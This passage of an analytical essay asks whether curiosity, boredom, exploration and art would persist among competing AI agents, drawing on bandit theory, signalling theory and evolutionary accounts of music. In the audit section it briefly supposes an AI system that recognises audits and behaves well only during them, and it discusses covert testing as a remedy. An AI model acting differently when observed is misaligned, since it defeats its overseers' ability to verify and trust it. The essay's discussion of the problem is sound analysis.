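The researchers say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in agents whose workings are hidden inside a network. Some experimental systems meet the first four requirements by design. WorldLLM, for example, writes hypotheses about its surroundings in ordinary language, revises them as it observes, and is rewarded only for learning. Prediction error worked best as its reward. Learning progress, which is better in theory, did worse because it was hard to estimate. No system yet meets all five requirements, though Schmidhuber had earlier proposed PowerPlay, a system that would invent its own problems.

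### Drive, training aid or label

In games, curiosity bonuses have mostly been a training aid. They fade during training, and finished agents don't need them. Taïga and colleagues found that agents trained without them could often do as well or better. Hu and colleagues also use a bonus as a training aid, although theirs rewards variety more than curiosity.

Much of what researchers now call curiosity in language models is curiosity in name only. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists majority voting under intrinsic motivation, though this method treats a model's most frequent answer as correct, which rewards the model for agreeing with itself and discourages novelty. A few research systems, such as WorldLLM, still use curiosity as a drive that guides an agent while it works. A similar drive may have led Gemini to learn recipes that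 nobody had asked for.

This record supports Branwen, and Yudkowsky and Soares, on tasks that people have already explored or that have known answers. It is weaker evidence about other tasks. Montezuma's Revenge has the same rooms every time, so an agent that has seen them all loses nothing when its bonus fades. If the rooms kept changing, the agent would need a bonus that recovered over time, like the bird's.

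## Does a changing, competitive world keep exploration worthwhile?

An agent that has found a good way to do something can keep using it (exploitation) or spend time looking for a better one (exploration). Curiosity and boredom both push people to explore. If an agent could learn enough to stop exploring permanently, it would no longer need curiosity or boredom.

### The quarrel over boredom

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would do most to ruin the future. By boredom he means a wish for a steady supply of new things to learn. People don't tire of breathing or thinking, but they do tire of playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers, even if the pixels change color.

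Yudkowsky thinks boredom may have evolved to make people explore, but that people now want novelty for its own sake. He sees no reason why other minds should. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would put a lot of resources into research at first and fewer as the discoveries dwindled. Throughout, it would repeat the best method it knew for making paperclips. He wonders whether people similarly tolerate repetition better as they age because a late discovery has less time to be useful.

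The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It gives a more extravagant example, a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might use up one galaxy over a million years, trying every plausible kind of cheesecake without repeating any. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the best kind it had found and eat that until the end of time, knowing that a human would be bored but not caring.

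A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* replied that such an agent stops exploring only because it has nothing left to explore. Until then, an efficient searcher avoids repeating what it has already explored, which looks like boredom from the outside. The commenter therefore called boredom "a universal instrumental value", but said it is only partly instrumental in humans. Yudkowsky answered in a 2011 interview that the way an ideal agent balances exploration and exploitation leads to a future that people would find boring and worthless. The commenter complained that he gave little argument for this.

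Yudkowsky and the commenter both expect an efficient agent to explore while exploring is worthwhile, and neither expects it to continue once there is nothing left to find. The open question is whether the agent will ever run out of things to find. In the cheesecake example it does, because Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the tastiness of each kind stays the same once the AI has learned it.

### What a trial is worth

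An invented example shows what happens without that assumption. An agent has a familiar option that yields 1 in every period. It also has an untried option that has a 0.1 probability of yielding 2 in every period and otherwise yields nothing. Every n periods, the untried option's yield is redrawn with the same probabilities, and the agent can see when this happens.

Suppose the agent tries the option once after each change. The trial itself pays 0.2 on average instead of 1, a loss of 0.8. One time in ten the option turns out to be good, and the agent then earns an extra 1 in each of the remaining n - 1 periods. The trial is therefore worth

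0.1(n - 1) - 0.8

This is a loss of 0.4 if n is 5, nothing if n is 9, and a gain of 9.1 if n is 100. Over 1,000 periods, an agent that makes only worthwhile trials does as follows:

| Periods between changes | Trials made | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (no change) | 1 | 99.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 91 |
| 20 | 50 | 55 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

If nothing changes, the agent needs only one trial, as with the cheesecake. As the world changes faster, the agent makes more trials and gains less from each, until exploring is no longer worthwhile. So a changing world favors exploration only if what the agent learns stays true for long enough to use. Branwen made the same point about curiosity in animals.

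The agent does worse if it cannot see the changes. The familiar option gives it 1 per period whether or not the other option has become good, so it can find out only by trying the other one. Suppose whether the other option is good is decided at random every 100 periods, and the agent tries it every 50. The agent then discovers a good option about 25 periods late on average and tries a bad one twice instead of once. Each change is now worth a little under 6 to it instead of 9.1.

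### The best rule for a world that stays put

Researchers call choices like these bandit problems, after the one-armed bandit, an old name for a slot machine. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found the best rule for a large class of them, with any number of options. The rule applies when each period of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ below 1, and when an option changes only while the agent is using it.

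The rule gives each option a number, now called its Gittins index. The index is the guaranteed payment per period that would make the agent indifferent between taking the money forever and trying the option first, with the freedom to switch to the money later. At each step the agent picks the option with the highest index, and no other strategy earns more on average.

For the untried option, the index λ solves this equation:

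λ/(1 - γ) = 0.2 + γ[0.1 × 2/(1 - γ) + 0.9 × λ/(1 - γ)]

The left side is the value of taking λ forever. The right side is the average payoff of one trial, followed by 2 forever if the option is good and λ forever if it isn't. The solution is

λ = 0.2/(1 - 0.9γ)

The option's average payoff is 0.2 in both cases, but its index rises from 0.36 when γ is 0.5 to 1.83 when γ is 0.99, because a more patient agent places more value on the chance to learn. The familiar option's index is 1, so the agent should try the other one only if γ is above 8/9. An agent with γ at 8/9 values the future as if each period had a one-in-nine chance of being the last, which gives it nine periods on average, the same break-even point as before.

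After one trial the index becomes either 2 or 0, and the agent never has a reason to test the option again. An agent with γ at 0.8 never tries it, because the index is then only 0.71. One time in ten, such an agent spends its whole life with the worse option, though it made the best possible choice given what it knew. Yudkowsky is right that in a world of this kind an ideal agent explores for a while and then stops.

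### What changing worlds take away

Gittins's rule is unreliable when options change while nobody is using them. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, note that these "restless" problems are notoriously hard, even for an agent that knows the odds of every change, and that researchers often use approximations instead.

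Besbes and his colleagues instead calculated how much any strategy must lose. They measure the loss as regret, which is how far the agent falls short of an all-knowing rival that picks the best option in every period. They limit how much the world can change with a "variation budget", V, which is the sum over all periods of the largest change in any option's average payoff. With K options, T periods and payoffs between 0 and 1, every strategy has a worst case in which

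regret ≥ C(KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

where C is a fixed number. If nothing changes, good strategies keep regret to about the square root of T.

The proof constructs a world in which every strategy has high regret. Suppose there are a million periods and V is 1. Divide the periods into 100 blocks of 10,000, and in each block let one randomly chosen option pay 0.51 on average while the others pay 0.50. Telling 0.51 from 0.50 takes roughly 10,000 tries, so by the time the agent could be confident which option is better, the block is over and the advantage has moved. The agent loses about 0.01 per period, or about 10,000 in all, compared with 1,000 for the square root of a million. These figures ignore constants. Besbes and colleagues also found a strategy whose regret comes close to this minimum.

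If V grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and no strategy ever closes the gap with an all-knowing agent. Exploring can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example with changes every 100 periods, average earnings between changes are 110 for an all-knowing agent, 109.1 for an agent that makes one trial, and 100 for an agent that never explores.

Agents in these worlds also have a reason to discard what they have learned. An agent that averages over more past observations is less likely to mistake luck for quality, but more of those observations are out of date. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, analyzed three ways of discarding them: starting over at regular intervals, keeping only recent observations, and giving each observation less weight as it ages. In the worst case, each loses at most a constant multiple of what the best possible strategy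 loses. An agent that discards old observations has to keep exploring to replace them.

However, real changes often follow patterns, such as seasons, and an agent that had learned the pattern could explore less than in the worst case.

### Rivals as a source of change

The cheesecake eater has no rivals, but if it did, they might change which strategies work while it was eating, as the two hide-and-seek teams kept doing to each other.

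Millidge thinks this happens widely. When a species does very well, others come under pressure to evolve ways of countering it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because the success of a strategy depends on how common it is. His example is plankton. A great many kinds coexist, although they compete very hard in water that is much the same everywhere, and no single super-plankton has displaced the rest. He adds that each organism has limited energy and so cannot excel at everything, and that each new species creates openings for others. He regards play and curiosity as simple drives that keep learners exploring, and suspects that competing AI systems might evolve values similar to ours.

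The plankton show that hard competition can preserve variety, but they are poor evidence that it preserves curiosity. Plankton can do the same thing all their lives while mutation produces alternatives and selection filters them. Branwen's fleet of single-minded robots works similarly. Adaptive rivals therefore guarantee at most that exploration happens somewhere, and the explorer may be the population or the company that owns the agents rather than any individual agent.

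Variety doesn't always last either, as seen in the Kempner Institute's small worlds and in the language models that set their own problems. If one competitor wins outright, as in Carlsmith's worst case, no rivals are left to counter it.

### When competition punishes exploration

A company that experiments on its customers gives some of them worse service today to improve it later, and competitors can take those customers in the meantime. Mansour, Slivkins and Wu (2017), in *Competing bandits*, built a mathematical model of this problem, and Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020), in *Competing Bandits*, combined the model's results with simulations.

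In the model, two firms face the same bandit problem. Users arrive one at a time and each chooses a firm, which then picks an option for that user and observes the result. Each firm learns only from its own users and must commit to a learning method in advance. Some methods explore well, while a "greedy" method always picks whatever looks best at the moment and usually performs badly on its own.

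If every user chooses the firm that offers the better expected result, each firm's best strategy is to be greedy, whatever the other firm does. In the earlier example, suppose firm B always gives users the familiar option, worth 1, while firm A has committed itself to trying the unknown option on its first user and then using whichever is better. The first user expects 0.2 from A and 1 from B, and chooses B. A has learned nothing, so every later user faces the same choice and also goes to B, although anyone who came after A's trial could expect 1.1.

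Now suppose one user in ten picks a firm at random, so each arrival has a 5 percent chance of going to A by accident. The other users can't see whether A has made its trial yet, but they know the firms' methods and how many people came before them. After 43 arrivals, the chance that A has made its trial reaches 89 percent, and the expected result at A rises just above 1. From then on, every user who isn't picking at random chooses A.

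Mansour and colleagues proved this for far more general cases. If some users choose firms at random, a firm with a sufficiently better learning method eventually wins all the other users. A firm can still defeat any method by mixing it with the greedy one, so the better method sometimes loses. If users are more likely to choose the better firm but don't all choose it, firms that explore well win under weaker conditions.

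The simulations use a different kind of user, who knows nothing about the firms' methods and chooses between them by their recent results. The greedy method often wins here too, because a firm that explores loses users, learns less as a result, and then loses more users, which Aridor and colleagues call a "death spiral". A firm that enters the market first does better to explore, while a latecomer often does better to be greedy. Users are better off when one firm has a head start than when both start together. But the greedy method sometimes loses even under fierce competition, because these firms start out knowing nothing about the odds.

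Aridor and colleagues conclude that exploration does best under moderate competition. A monopolist has little reason to improve, while a firm in a very competitive market can't keep exploring unless some customers will come even after a bad result.

The model leaves out two things that matter for AI agents. Its options never change, so it doesn't show how competing firms would fare in a changing world. The greedy firm would presumably do worse, since what it knows would go out of date, but the exploring firm would also have to find willing customers again after every change. The model's firms also learn only by serving customers, whereas an AI company can explore in a simulator or with its own staff, where a failed experiment drives no customers away. So the death spiral is a stronger reason to expect little exploration from agents at work than to expect little in training.

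### Exploring without a taste for novelty

The mathematics supports the claim that exploration stays useful in a world that changes at a moderate pace. A liking for novelty may not stay useful, though, because an agent can explore for other reasons.

Suppose one agent calculates the value of each trial, like the agent in the table, while a rival also enjoys novelty and adds 0.5 to that value. When the untried option changes every 20 periods, both try it and earn the same. When it changes every 5, only the rival tries it, because its enjoyment outweighs the expected loss of 0.4. The rival then earns 8 percent less than the agent that stays with the familiar option, which would put it at a competitive disadvantage. If nothing changes, the rival also keeps looking for novelty after there is nothing useful left to find.

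Enjoying novelty helps if the agent underestimates the odds that an untried option is good. Suppose chance decides every 15 periods whether the option is good, and two agents both put the probability at 5 percent when it is really 10 percent. Both expect a trial to lose 0.2 on average, so the agent that only calculates doesn't try it. The agent that enjoys novelty does, and gains 0.6 on average. A taste for novelty is therefore worth having only for agents that tend to underestimate the unknown.

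Even this insurance needn't be a feeling. Wei and Srivastava's methods build on the same kind of formula as the opportunity-cost account of boredom, which gives a bonus to rarely chosen options. If an agent gives each observation 1 percent less weight with every period that passes, 50 tries of an option in a row count as about 40 right after the last one. After 300 periods without trying it, they count as about 2, so the bonus is high again and the agent tries the option again. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* remarked that people's interest in things that once bored them recovers in the same way, so strawberries every six months may stay enjoyable. The formula reproduces this timing without any term for enjoyment.

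Human boredom also seems to depend on more than how often someone has done something. Danckert and Elpidorou (2023), in *In search of boredom*, propose that it signals that a person has left an optimal zone of mental engagement, either because a task lacks meaning or because the person is struggling to attend to it. Such a signal might keep people away both from places with nothing left to learn, like the example's worlds that never change, and from places too confusing to learn anything in, like its worlds that change every 5 periods. An agent that couldn't work out n for itself would find the signal a useful proxy.

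Some designers have built such proxies deliberately. In *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2019), Yu, Chang and Kanai describe an algorithm in which boredom and curiosity work together, and report that it explores effectively and better predicts what the agent's actions will do. That is a reason to use the two drives in training, but it doesn't show whether they would survive competition.

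An experiment could test that by having two kinds of agent compete for the same resources in a world where rivals adapt. One kind would have a fixed reward for novelty, and the other would estimate the value of each trial. The researchers would vary how fast the world changed and how much computing each agent had, and would copy the agents that did best. If the agents with the novelty reward competed successfully only when computing was scarce, the reward would be a substitute for calculation, and more computing would eventually eliminate it. If they also competed successfully when computing was plentiful, the most likely reason would be that rivals kept acting in ways that no calculation had allowed for.

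## Art and music as signals, and cheaper ways to prove quality

A peahen choosing a mate, a firm hiring an accountant and a customer choosing an AI agent all want qualities they can't see directly, and every candidate has a reason to claim them. Some researchers think art and music evolved to make such claims believable, because a good song is hard to produce without a good memory, good health and spare time. If so, competition might preserve art among AI agents, unless they found an easier way to prove their quality.

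### Why a costly display can be convincing

Suppose that some singers are healthy and others are sick, and that being taken for healthy is worth 10 to either kind. Practicing an elaborate song harms a healthy singer by 4 and a sick one by 12, because it uses up strength that the sick singer needs to recover. The healthy singer gains 6 overall by singing, while the sick one would lose 2 even if everybody believed the song, and so stays quiet. Listeners can therefore trust the song without examining the singer.

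Now suppose a doctor examines singers for a fee of 1 and never makes a mistake. A sick singer has no reason to go, but a healthy one who pays the fee gains 9 instead of 6, so singers who still rely on songs fall behind.

It is tempting to conclude that the song convinces because it is wasteful. The ethologist Amotz Zahavi argued this in 1975 and later made it a general law, the handicap principle. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, reject the principle, and say that neither theory nor evidence supports it. What keeps a signal honest is that bluffing is a worse bargain than telling the truth. Changing the costs in the example shows this:

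| Cost to a healthy singer | Cost to a sick singer | Who would sing if listeners believed the song | Can listeners trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | Healthy singers | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | Both | No |
| 12 | 12 | Neither | Nobody sings |
| 0 | 12 | Healthy singers | Yes |

Listeners can trust a song even when healthy singers lose nothing by singing it. A difference in benefits can also make a song trustworthy. If singing lowers every singer's fitness by 4 units, but being believed raises a healthy singer's fitness by 10 and a sick one's by only 3, only the healthy ones sing.

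Most biologists accepted Zahavi's idea after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that seemed to vindicate it. In the model, low-quality males lose more fitness than high-quality males for each increase in display. Penn and Számadó point out that selection in this model favors males who put an efficient amount of resources into display, which limits waste. If waste made signals honest, a less wasteful signal would always be less reliable, and art's wastefulness would protect it from replacement. If only the difference in burden between low- and high-quality signalers matters, competition should push agents toward signals that use as few of honest senders' resources as possible.

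Signals may also be only partly honest. Suppose the song costs a sick singer 6 instead of 12, so that bluffing would pay if listeners always believed it. Listeners may then come to believe only 60 percent of songs. A sick singer now expects to gain 6 at a cost of 6, so only some sick singers sing. A healthy singer still gains 2 on average. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) simulated a game in which one animal can ask another for help that it may not need. When both kinds of signaling were possible, evolution was far more likely to produce partly honest signals than handicaps. The less reliable a display is, the more an audit can improve on it. In this example, the doctor would raise a healthy singer's gain from 2 to 9.

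### Did art evolve to win mates or prestige?

In *Precis of 'The mating mind'*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller summarizes the best-known case that art is a signal. He starts by noting that people have tried for more than a century to explain how art, music and humor help us survive, and have failed. Natural selection tends to find the same efficient solutions in many species, whereas mate choice often produces extravagant traits that only one species has. Male bowerbirds, for example, build elaborate structures and decorate them with flowers, shells and feathers. A female inspects several of these structures, mates with the builder of the one she likes best, and raises her young in a separate nest.

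Miller then suggests that a person could learn about a potential mate's genes from their art. Everybody carries some harmful mutations, which nobody can see, and a mate with fewer of them will tend to have healthier children. About half of our genes affect the growth of the brain, so a mentally demanding performance gives evidence about many genes at once. *Cognitive Traits as Sexually-Selected Fitness Indicators* (Klasios, 2013) explains the general principle with an animal that has to eat a lot to grow its ornament. The animal needs sharp eyes, stealth and speed to find the food, so the ornament reflects all these abilities.

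Vocabulary is Miller's most detailed example. An adult knows about 60,000 words, but Basic English, an artificial language with 850, is enough for trade, cooperation, threats and news, and people have written biology textbooks in it. He infers that most words serve to show off the speaker. But expressing an idea with so few words may be slower or less precise, so a large vocabulary may have practical uses too.

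Miller once thought that women had chosen creative men in a self-reinforcing process like the one that may have produced some birds' plumage. He dropped this idea because it predicted large differences between men's and women's brains and intelligence. He now thinks that both sexes displayed and were choosy about mates. He also concedes that his theory may give courtship too much weight compared with other uses of language and creativity, such as teaching children and making friends.

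Part of the theory relies on the handicap principle, which Penn and Számadó reject. Miller thinks that intelligence is probably an "index", a trait that reveals quality directly without much waste, but that art, music and humor are more likely handicaps. The theory could work without handicaps, though. A long poem is harder to learn for a person with a poor memory, and that difference could make reciting it a reliable sign of memory even if a good performer wasted little time on it.

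Straffon (2021), in *The Peacock Fallacy*, agrees that art is a signal but denies that it advertises genes. She draws on the economist Thorstein Veblen's observation that the upper classes spent lavishly on sports and art to show their rank. On her account, art shows skill, education, taste and wealth, and brings its maker or owner prestige. Prestige also attracts mates, so she expects people to choose artists for what they can provide now rather than for what their children will inherit.

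Her evidence comes mostly from research on marriage and on other kinds of display. In foraging societies, good hunters often have more children than other men. If hunting advertised good genes, those children should also be much more likely to survive, but they are not. Children of prestigious men with better access to resources do survive more often. She also notes that small children make art and that women make as much of it as men. Miller says his theory best explains behavior that is more common in young adults than in children and more conspicuous in men than in women.

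### What the tests found

If music evolved to win mates, as the mate-choice theory holds, musical people should have more of them. *Did sexual selection shape human music?*, by Mosing, Verweij and colleagues, is the largest test of the theory, with over 10,000 Swedish twins. According to Pacific Standard's *Musicians May Not Have Better Sex Lives After All*, the twins took tests of pitch, melody and rhythm, and rated their musical achievement from 1 (no involvement in music) to 7 (a professional with major recognition).

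Most of the links between music and mating were too weak to be significant, or were the opposite of what we'd expect if music evolved as a courtship signal. Men and women with a better musical ear first had sex later than others, and musical people were less inclined toward short-term relationships. The exception was that men with higher musical achievement had more children, but the correlation was only 0.09, so musical achievement accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in how many children men had.

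Because identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, the researchers could also estimate how much musical ability depends on genes. Genes accounted for 57 percent of the variation in musical achievement among men but only about 9 percent among women, though the figure for women could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 32 percent. If the 9 percent estimate is right, a suitor could learn little about a woman's genes from her musical achievement. A good ear was a better candidate for a genetic signal, with genes accounting for 38 percent of the variation in men and 51 percent in women. In men, some of the same genes seemed to influence both a good ear and intelligence, which fits Miller's idea that music reveals mental quality, but men with a better ear didn't have more partners.

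Modern Swedes use contraception, so their family sizes are weak evidence about reproductive success in prehistory, and the survey didn't measure how desirable people's partners were. Wassiliwizky and colleagues (2023) add in *How being perceived to be an artist boosts feelings of attraction* that most of the survey's measures were not designed to test this theory. The result is evidence against a large effect of music on mating in modern Sweden, but not against a small effect or one in the distant past.

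Sorokowski, Kowal and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the art as adaptation hypothesis through artistic practice and reproductive success*, looked for the effect in a setting closer to the one Miller has in mind. They interviewed 101 carvers and 130 other men from the Asmat and Kamoro peoples of Papua, Indonesia. Both peoples are famous for their woodcarving and hold master carvers in high regard. The carvers had an average of 4.45 children and the other men had 3.64, a difference that remained after the researchers adjusted for age.

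The link between carving and large families disappeared once the researchers also allowed for conscientiousness, creativity and coordination. They had measured these with a questionnaire, a test of how many uses a man could think of for a stone in 30 seconds, and a task of fitting pegs into a board. The simplest explanation is that diligent, inventive, dexterous men tend both to carve and to have large families. If carving worked as an advertisement, a carver should still have had an advantage over an equally diligent man who didn't carve, because women could see the carver's diligence in his work. But villagers know each other well and may not need carvings to tell who is diligent. Carving might also make men more diligent and creative, and interviews at a single time can't rule that out.

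*The Collector Hypothesis* (Sorokowski, Luty and colleagues, 2024) gives the prestige theory better support. In the same region, an interviewer described to 76 women and 104 men two men of the same age who both had many carvings. One had made his carvings, and the other only owned them. Of the women, 55 said they would rather marry the owner, and 65 thought he had the higher status. Of the men, 99 thought the owner had the higher status and 101 thought he was more successful with women, though they split almost evenly on which man had more children.

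If the carvings had impressed people mainly as proof of the maker's abilities, people should have preferred the carver to the owner. The men were imaginary, however, and people may have assumed the owner was rich. The researchers also didn't include a man without carvings, so the answers don't show that carvers are unattractive.

Other evidence is mixed. Sorokowski and colleagues cite research in which artists or creative people in Western countries reported more sexual partners, but also a study in Papua in which more creative men had fewer children and partners. In an experiment they attribute to Wassiliwizky and colleagues, people preferred artistic to non-artistic individuals on almost every scale. But when the alternative was a teacher, a physician or a mechanic, the musician did worse than most. *How music-induced emotions affect sexual attraction* describes an experiment that paired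 faces with musical improvisations of varying quality. Better improvisation generally raised the face's ratings, but the attractiveness of the face mattered far more.

### Would agents without mates still need to impress?

Bostrom considers whether advanced agents might keep play, art and even consciousness as hard-to-fake signals, and gives three reasons to doubt it. The first is that much of the flamboyant display in nature serves to attract mates, but technologically advanced beings may reproduce without sex. An upload can copy itself, and a company can copy an AI system.

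This objection would be serious if Miller were right about what art is for, but the evidence from the twins and the woodcarvers makes that less likely. If art mainly wins prestige, agents that never mate could still benefit from it. Developers also choose which systems to copy, and customers choose which to pay for, so an agent that impresses them will leave more copies, just as a male bowerbird with an attractive bower fathers more chicks.

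### Audits instead of display

Bostrom's second reason for doubt is that audits could replace display. He observes that professional lenders already trust bank statements and ownership certificates more than designer suits and Rolex watches. In future, auditing firms might inspect a client directly and certify its qualities. Faking a certificate would still be expensive, but an honest client could get one for much less than a flamboyant display.

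Copying makes audits cheaper still. If an audit costs 1,000 and a company runs a thousand identical copies of the system, the audit costs 1 per copy. The company would have to prove that the copies are identical, but a computer can compare two files quickly. The saving shrinks if the agents learn on the job, because they become different from one another and the certificate goes out of date.

Making the audit reliable is harder. KataGo plays Go far better than any human but lost to an attacker that amateurs can beat. The Overcooked agent did well with a copy of itself but badly with a different partner, and GPT-5 brewed its potions well but did badly on the surprise test. In each case, an auditor who looked only at the first result would have certified an ability that the system didn't have.

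In the example of the singers, these errors can erase the audit's advantage over singing. Suppose an audit costs 1 and certification is worth 10, but the audit passes bad agents 40 percent of the time. A bad agent then expects to gain 4 for a fee of 1, so it applies. Auditors could keep it out by raising the fee to 4, but an honest agent would then gain 6, the same as by singing. If the audit passed bad agents more often and relied on its fee alone to keep them out, it would be worse than singing.

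A deposit works better than a high fee. If every applicant pays a fee of 1 and leaves a deposit that it loses if it fails, a deposit of just over 5 is enough to deter the bad agent. The honest agent gets its deposit back and still gains 9. Even if the audit wrongly failed one honest agent in twenty, honest agents would gain about 8.25 on average. Penn and Számadó similarly argue that punishing cheats can keep animal signals honest without anything that should be called a handicap.

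No deposit helps if a bad agent always passes the audit, which an AI system might do if it could tell audits from ordinary work and behaved well only during them. One remedy would be to test agents without their knowledge. Another would be to hold the deposit until the job was done and return it only if the agent had worked honestly. The second remedy depends on somebody noticing bad work and on the agent, or its owner, having something to lose.

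A song would not solve the problem either. In the animal examples, the display and the hidden quality depend on the same body, so a sick animal has fewer resources for either. An AI system's musical skill has no such connection to its honesty, so a system that intends to cheat its customers can write a song as easily as an honest one can.

Art might work better as evidence of general ability, since the same network may write both poems and computer code, and a more capable network may do both better. But a weak agent could get its poem from a stronger one, just as the owner of the carvings got them from someone else. A listener could prevent this by isolating the agent and demanding a new poem on the spot, but a customer who needed code would do better to ask for code in such an audit.

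Machines that produce art easily also weaken it as a signal among people. A cover letter serves a little of the same function. Suppose a careful letter used to take a keen applicant 4 units of effort and an indifferent one 12, because the indifferent one had to find out about the job first. If a language model writes both letters with almost no effort from either applicant, both send a good one, as when the song took every singer 4 units, and the employer learns nothing from it. The employer can turn to interviews, trial work or references, which are closer to audits than to display. A carving still shows labor if the buyer knows that someone made it by hand, but the buyer now needs a way to know that.

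### Would the display be worth keeping?

Bostrom still worries that costly display is often worthless in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying property, and gang violence can be a display too. Music and poetry arguably make life better apart from anything they signal, but he is less sure about fashion. Future signals might be pleasant, like a nightingale's song, or unpleasant, like a toad's croak.

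The prestige theory strengthens this doubt. If an audience mainly wants to know that someone has resources to spare, that person could prove it by destroying some of them or by buying art that someone else made. The computers that maintain the cryptocurrency Bitcoin already make a similar display, proving that they have spent computing power by solving puzzles whose answers have no other use. The puzzles make fraud expensive without producing art.

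Display should therefore last among AI agents only under fairly narrow conditions. Somebody must be choosing between agents based on a quality that can't be checked directly, and audits must be unreliable or expensive. Deposits and past records must also be unavailable, as they might be between strangers who will deal with each other only once. Finally, the display must be harder for bad agents than for good ones. Art meets this last condition when making it requires the ability the audience cares about, so it suits an agent seeking work as a composer much better than one seeking to manage somebody's savings.

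Whether such a display would look like art depends on the audience. Straffon observes that good signals are easy to notice and remember, and visual art achieves this through contrast, rhythm, repetition and exaggeration, which exploit how human senses work. Miller likewise thinks that quirks of the chooser's senses and mind helped shape ornaments. As long as people do the choosing, agents that need to impress them will have a reason to offer melodies, pictures and stories, whether or not the agents enjoy making them. If software does the choosing, as when one company's purchasing program picks another company's agent, the most effective display will be whatever that program responds to, which could be a string of characters meaningless to people.

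## Art and music as by-products or social bonds

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker called music "auditory cheesecake". People enjoy cheesecake because they evolved a taste for fat and sugar, not for cheesecake itself. He argued that music likewise has no function of its own and pleases people by stimulating abilities that evolved for other reasons, mainly language, but also telling sounds apart in a noisy place, hearing emotion in a cry and controlling movement. If he is right, music has no function that AI agents would need to replace, and they would keep it only if it came along with something else they needed.

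### Replies to the cheesecake theory

Some replies accept that people invented music but deny that it is useless. The neuroscientist Aniruddh Patel compares it to reading, which people invented using brain systems that had evolved for other purposes. Learning to read changes the brain, and Patel thinks music does too. He also suggested that music, once invented, might have helped hold groups together. *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding* (Savage, Loui and colleagues, 2021) builds on this suggestion. Inventions can redirect evolution. Dairy farming, for example, gave an advantage to people who could digest milk as adults. Singing together might likewise have favored people with a better ear for music.

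John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, replied that art may help organize the mind. Children have to learn to guess other people's motives, and stories let them practice without the risk of misjudging a real enemy. The pleasure of a story would then be a motivational proxy, like the kitten's pleasure in pouncing. This theory is as hard to test as the practice theory of play, because people who enjoy stories differ from others in many ways. If it is right, AI agents would still have little reason to keep art, since a copy could inherit a mind that stories had already organized.

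Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of music in credible signaling*, reject the by-product theory outright. They point out that music appears throughout a representative sample of human societies, that newborns are sensitive to rhythm and melody, that music has a grammar-like structure, and that some people are tone-deaf. The linguist Evelina Leivada replies in *The origins of music in (musi)language* (2021) that language is also universal, develops early and has a grammar, so a by-product of language could share all these features. Most studies of tone-deaf people also find problems with language. Her reply removes much of the evidence against the by-product theory, but doesn't show that the theory is true.

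### Singing instead of grooming

Monkeys and apes maintain friendships by grooming each other's fur, one partner at a time. If each friendship took ten minutes of grooming a day, an ape that groomed everyone would spend just over three hours a day on it in a group of 20, and more than eight in a group of 50. Robin Dunbar argues that as human groups grew, people needed a way to bond with many others at once, and that laughter and music provided one.

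Savage and colleagues explain how music might create social bonds. A steady beat, a small set of fixed pitches and a lot of repetition make a song predictable, so people can join in and stay together. The brain rewards correct predictions, and the singers come to associate the pleasure with each other. These features are much less useful to a soloist trying to impress a mate. Savage and colleagues also cite a survey of song across societies, in which all 20 of the common settings for song, including weddings, mourning, healing and work, relate to social bonds. But they count calming oneself with music as bonding if it brings other people to mind. It is hard to think of a use of music that definition would exclude, and Fritz (2021), in *Is the MSB hypothesis (music as a coevolved system for social bonding)*, warns that a theory this broad will be hard to test.

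Mehr and colleagues also object that friends walking through a dangerous neighborhood at night stay close together for safety and don't need to sing to do so. They add that evolution should favor a person who benefits from the goodwill that singing creates in others but feels none in return. Finally, they argue that music is an inefficient way to coordinate a group. The coxswain of a rowing crew, for example, shouts "row!" instead of singing.

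A commentary in the same journal issue argues in response that the brain's systems for hearing, movement and reward are so closely connected that a mutation would be unlikely to remove the goodwill without damaging something else. It adds that language can divide people as well as coordinate them, because it gives them things to disagree about.

### Singing as proof

Mehr and colleagues propose that music evolved as a credible signal in two situations. In one, a group performs for outsiders. People can sing and dance closely in time only after practicing together, so a good performance shows rivals and possible allies that the group has cooperated for a long time. In the other, a parent sings to a baby. A parent can't sing and talk to somebody else at the same time, so the song is better evidence of attention than a touch or a glance.

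As evidence for the group signal, they cite magpie-larks, Australian birds that sing duets. Pairs that had been together longer coordinated better, and males defending a territory sang more in response to recordings of well-coordinated duets than of poorly coordinated ones. In an experiment with people, listeners rated musicians as a stronger coalition when their instruments were in time than when they were consistently out of time. But the ratings did not differ reliably between music in time and scrambled music, even though the scrambled music should have sounded the least practiced.

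The evidence about babies is better. Songs for infants turned up in every society in a sample of field recordings, and listeners who knew neither the language nor the culture could reliably recognize them. Two rare genetic conditions provide another test. Babies with Angelman syndrome demand more of their mothers than other babies do, and people with the condition relax less when they hear music. Babies with Prader-Willi syndrome demand less, and people with it relax more. Mehr and colleagues would expect this if songs satisfy a demand for attention, although people with Prader-Willi syndrome also have trouble perceiving pitch.

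Pinker admires the theory but doubts it. In *Sex and drugs and rock and roll* (2021), he argues that if war songs and lullabies came first, they should be more universal than love songs or dance music. The survey of 20 kinds of song, which he co-wrote, found them all about equally widespread. He also complains that the theory gives no role to the most obvious fact about music, that people enjoy it. He doesn't see what could stop clever animals with a sense of pleasure from finding ways to stimulate it, as people do with recreational drugs.

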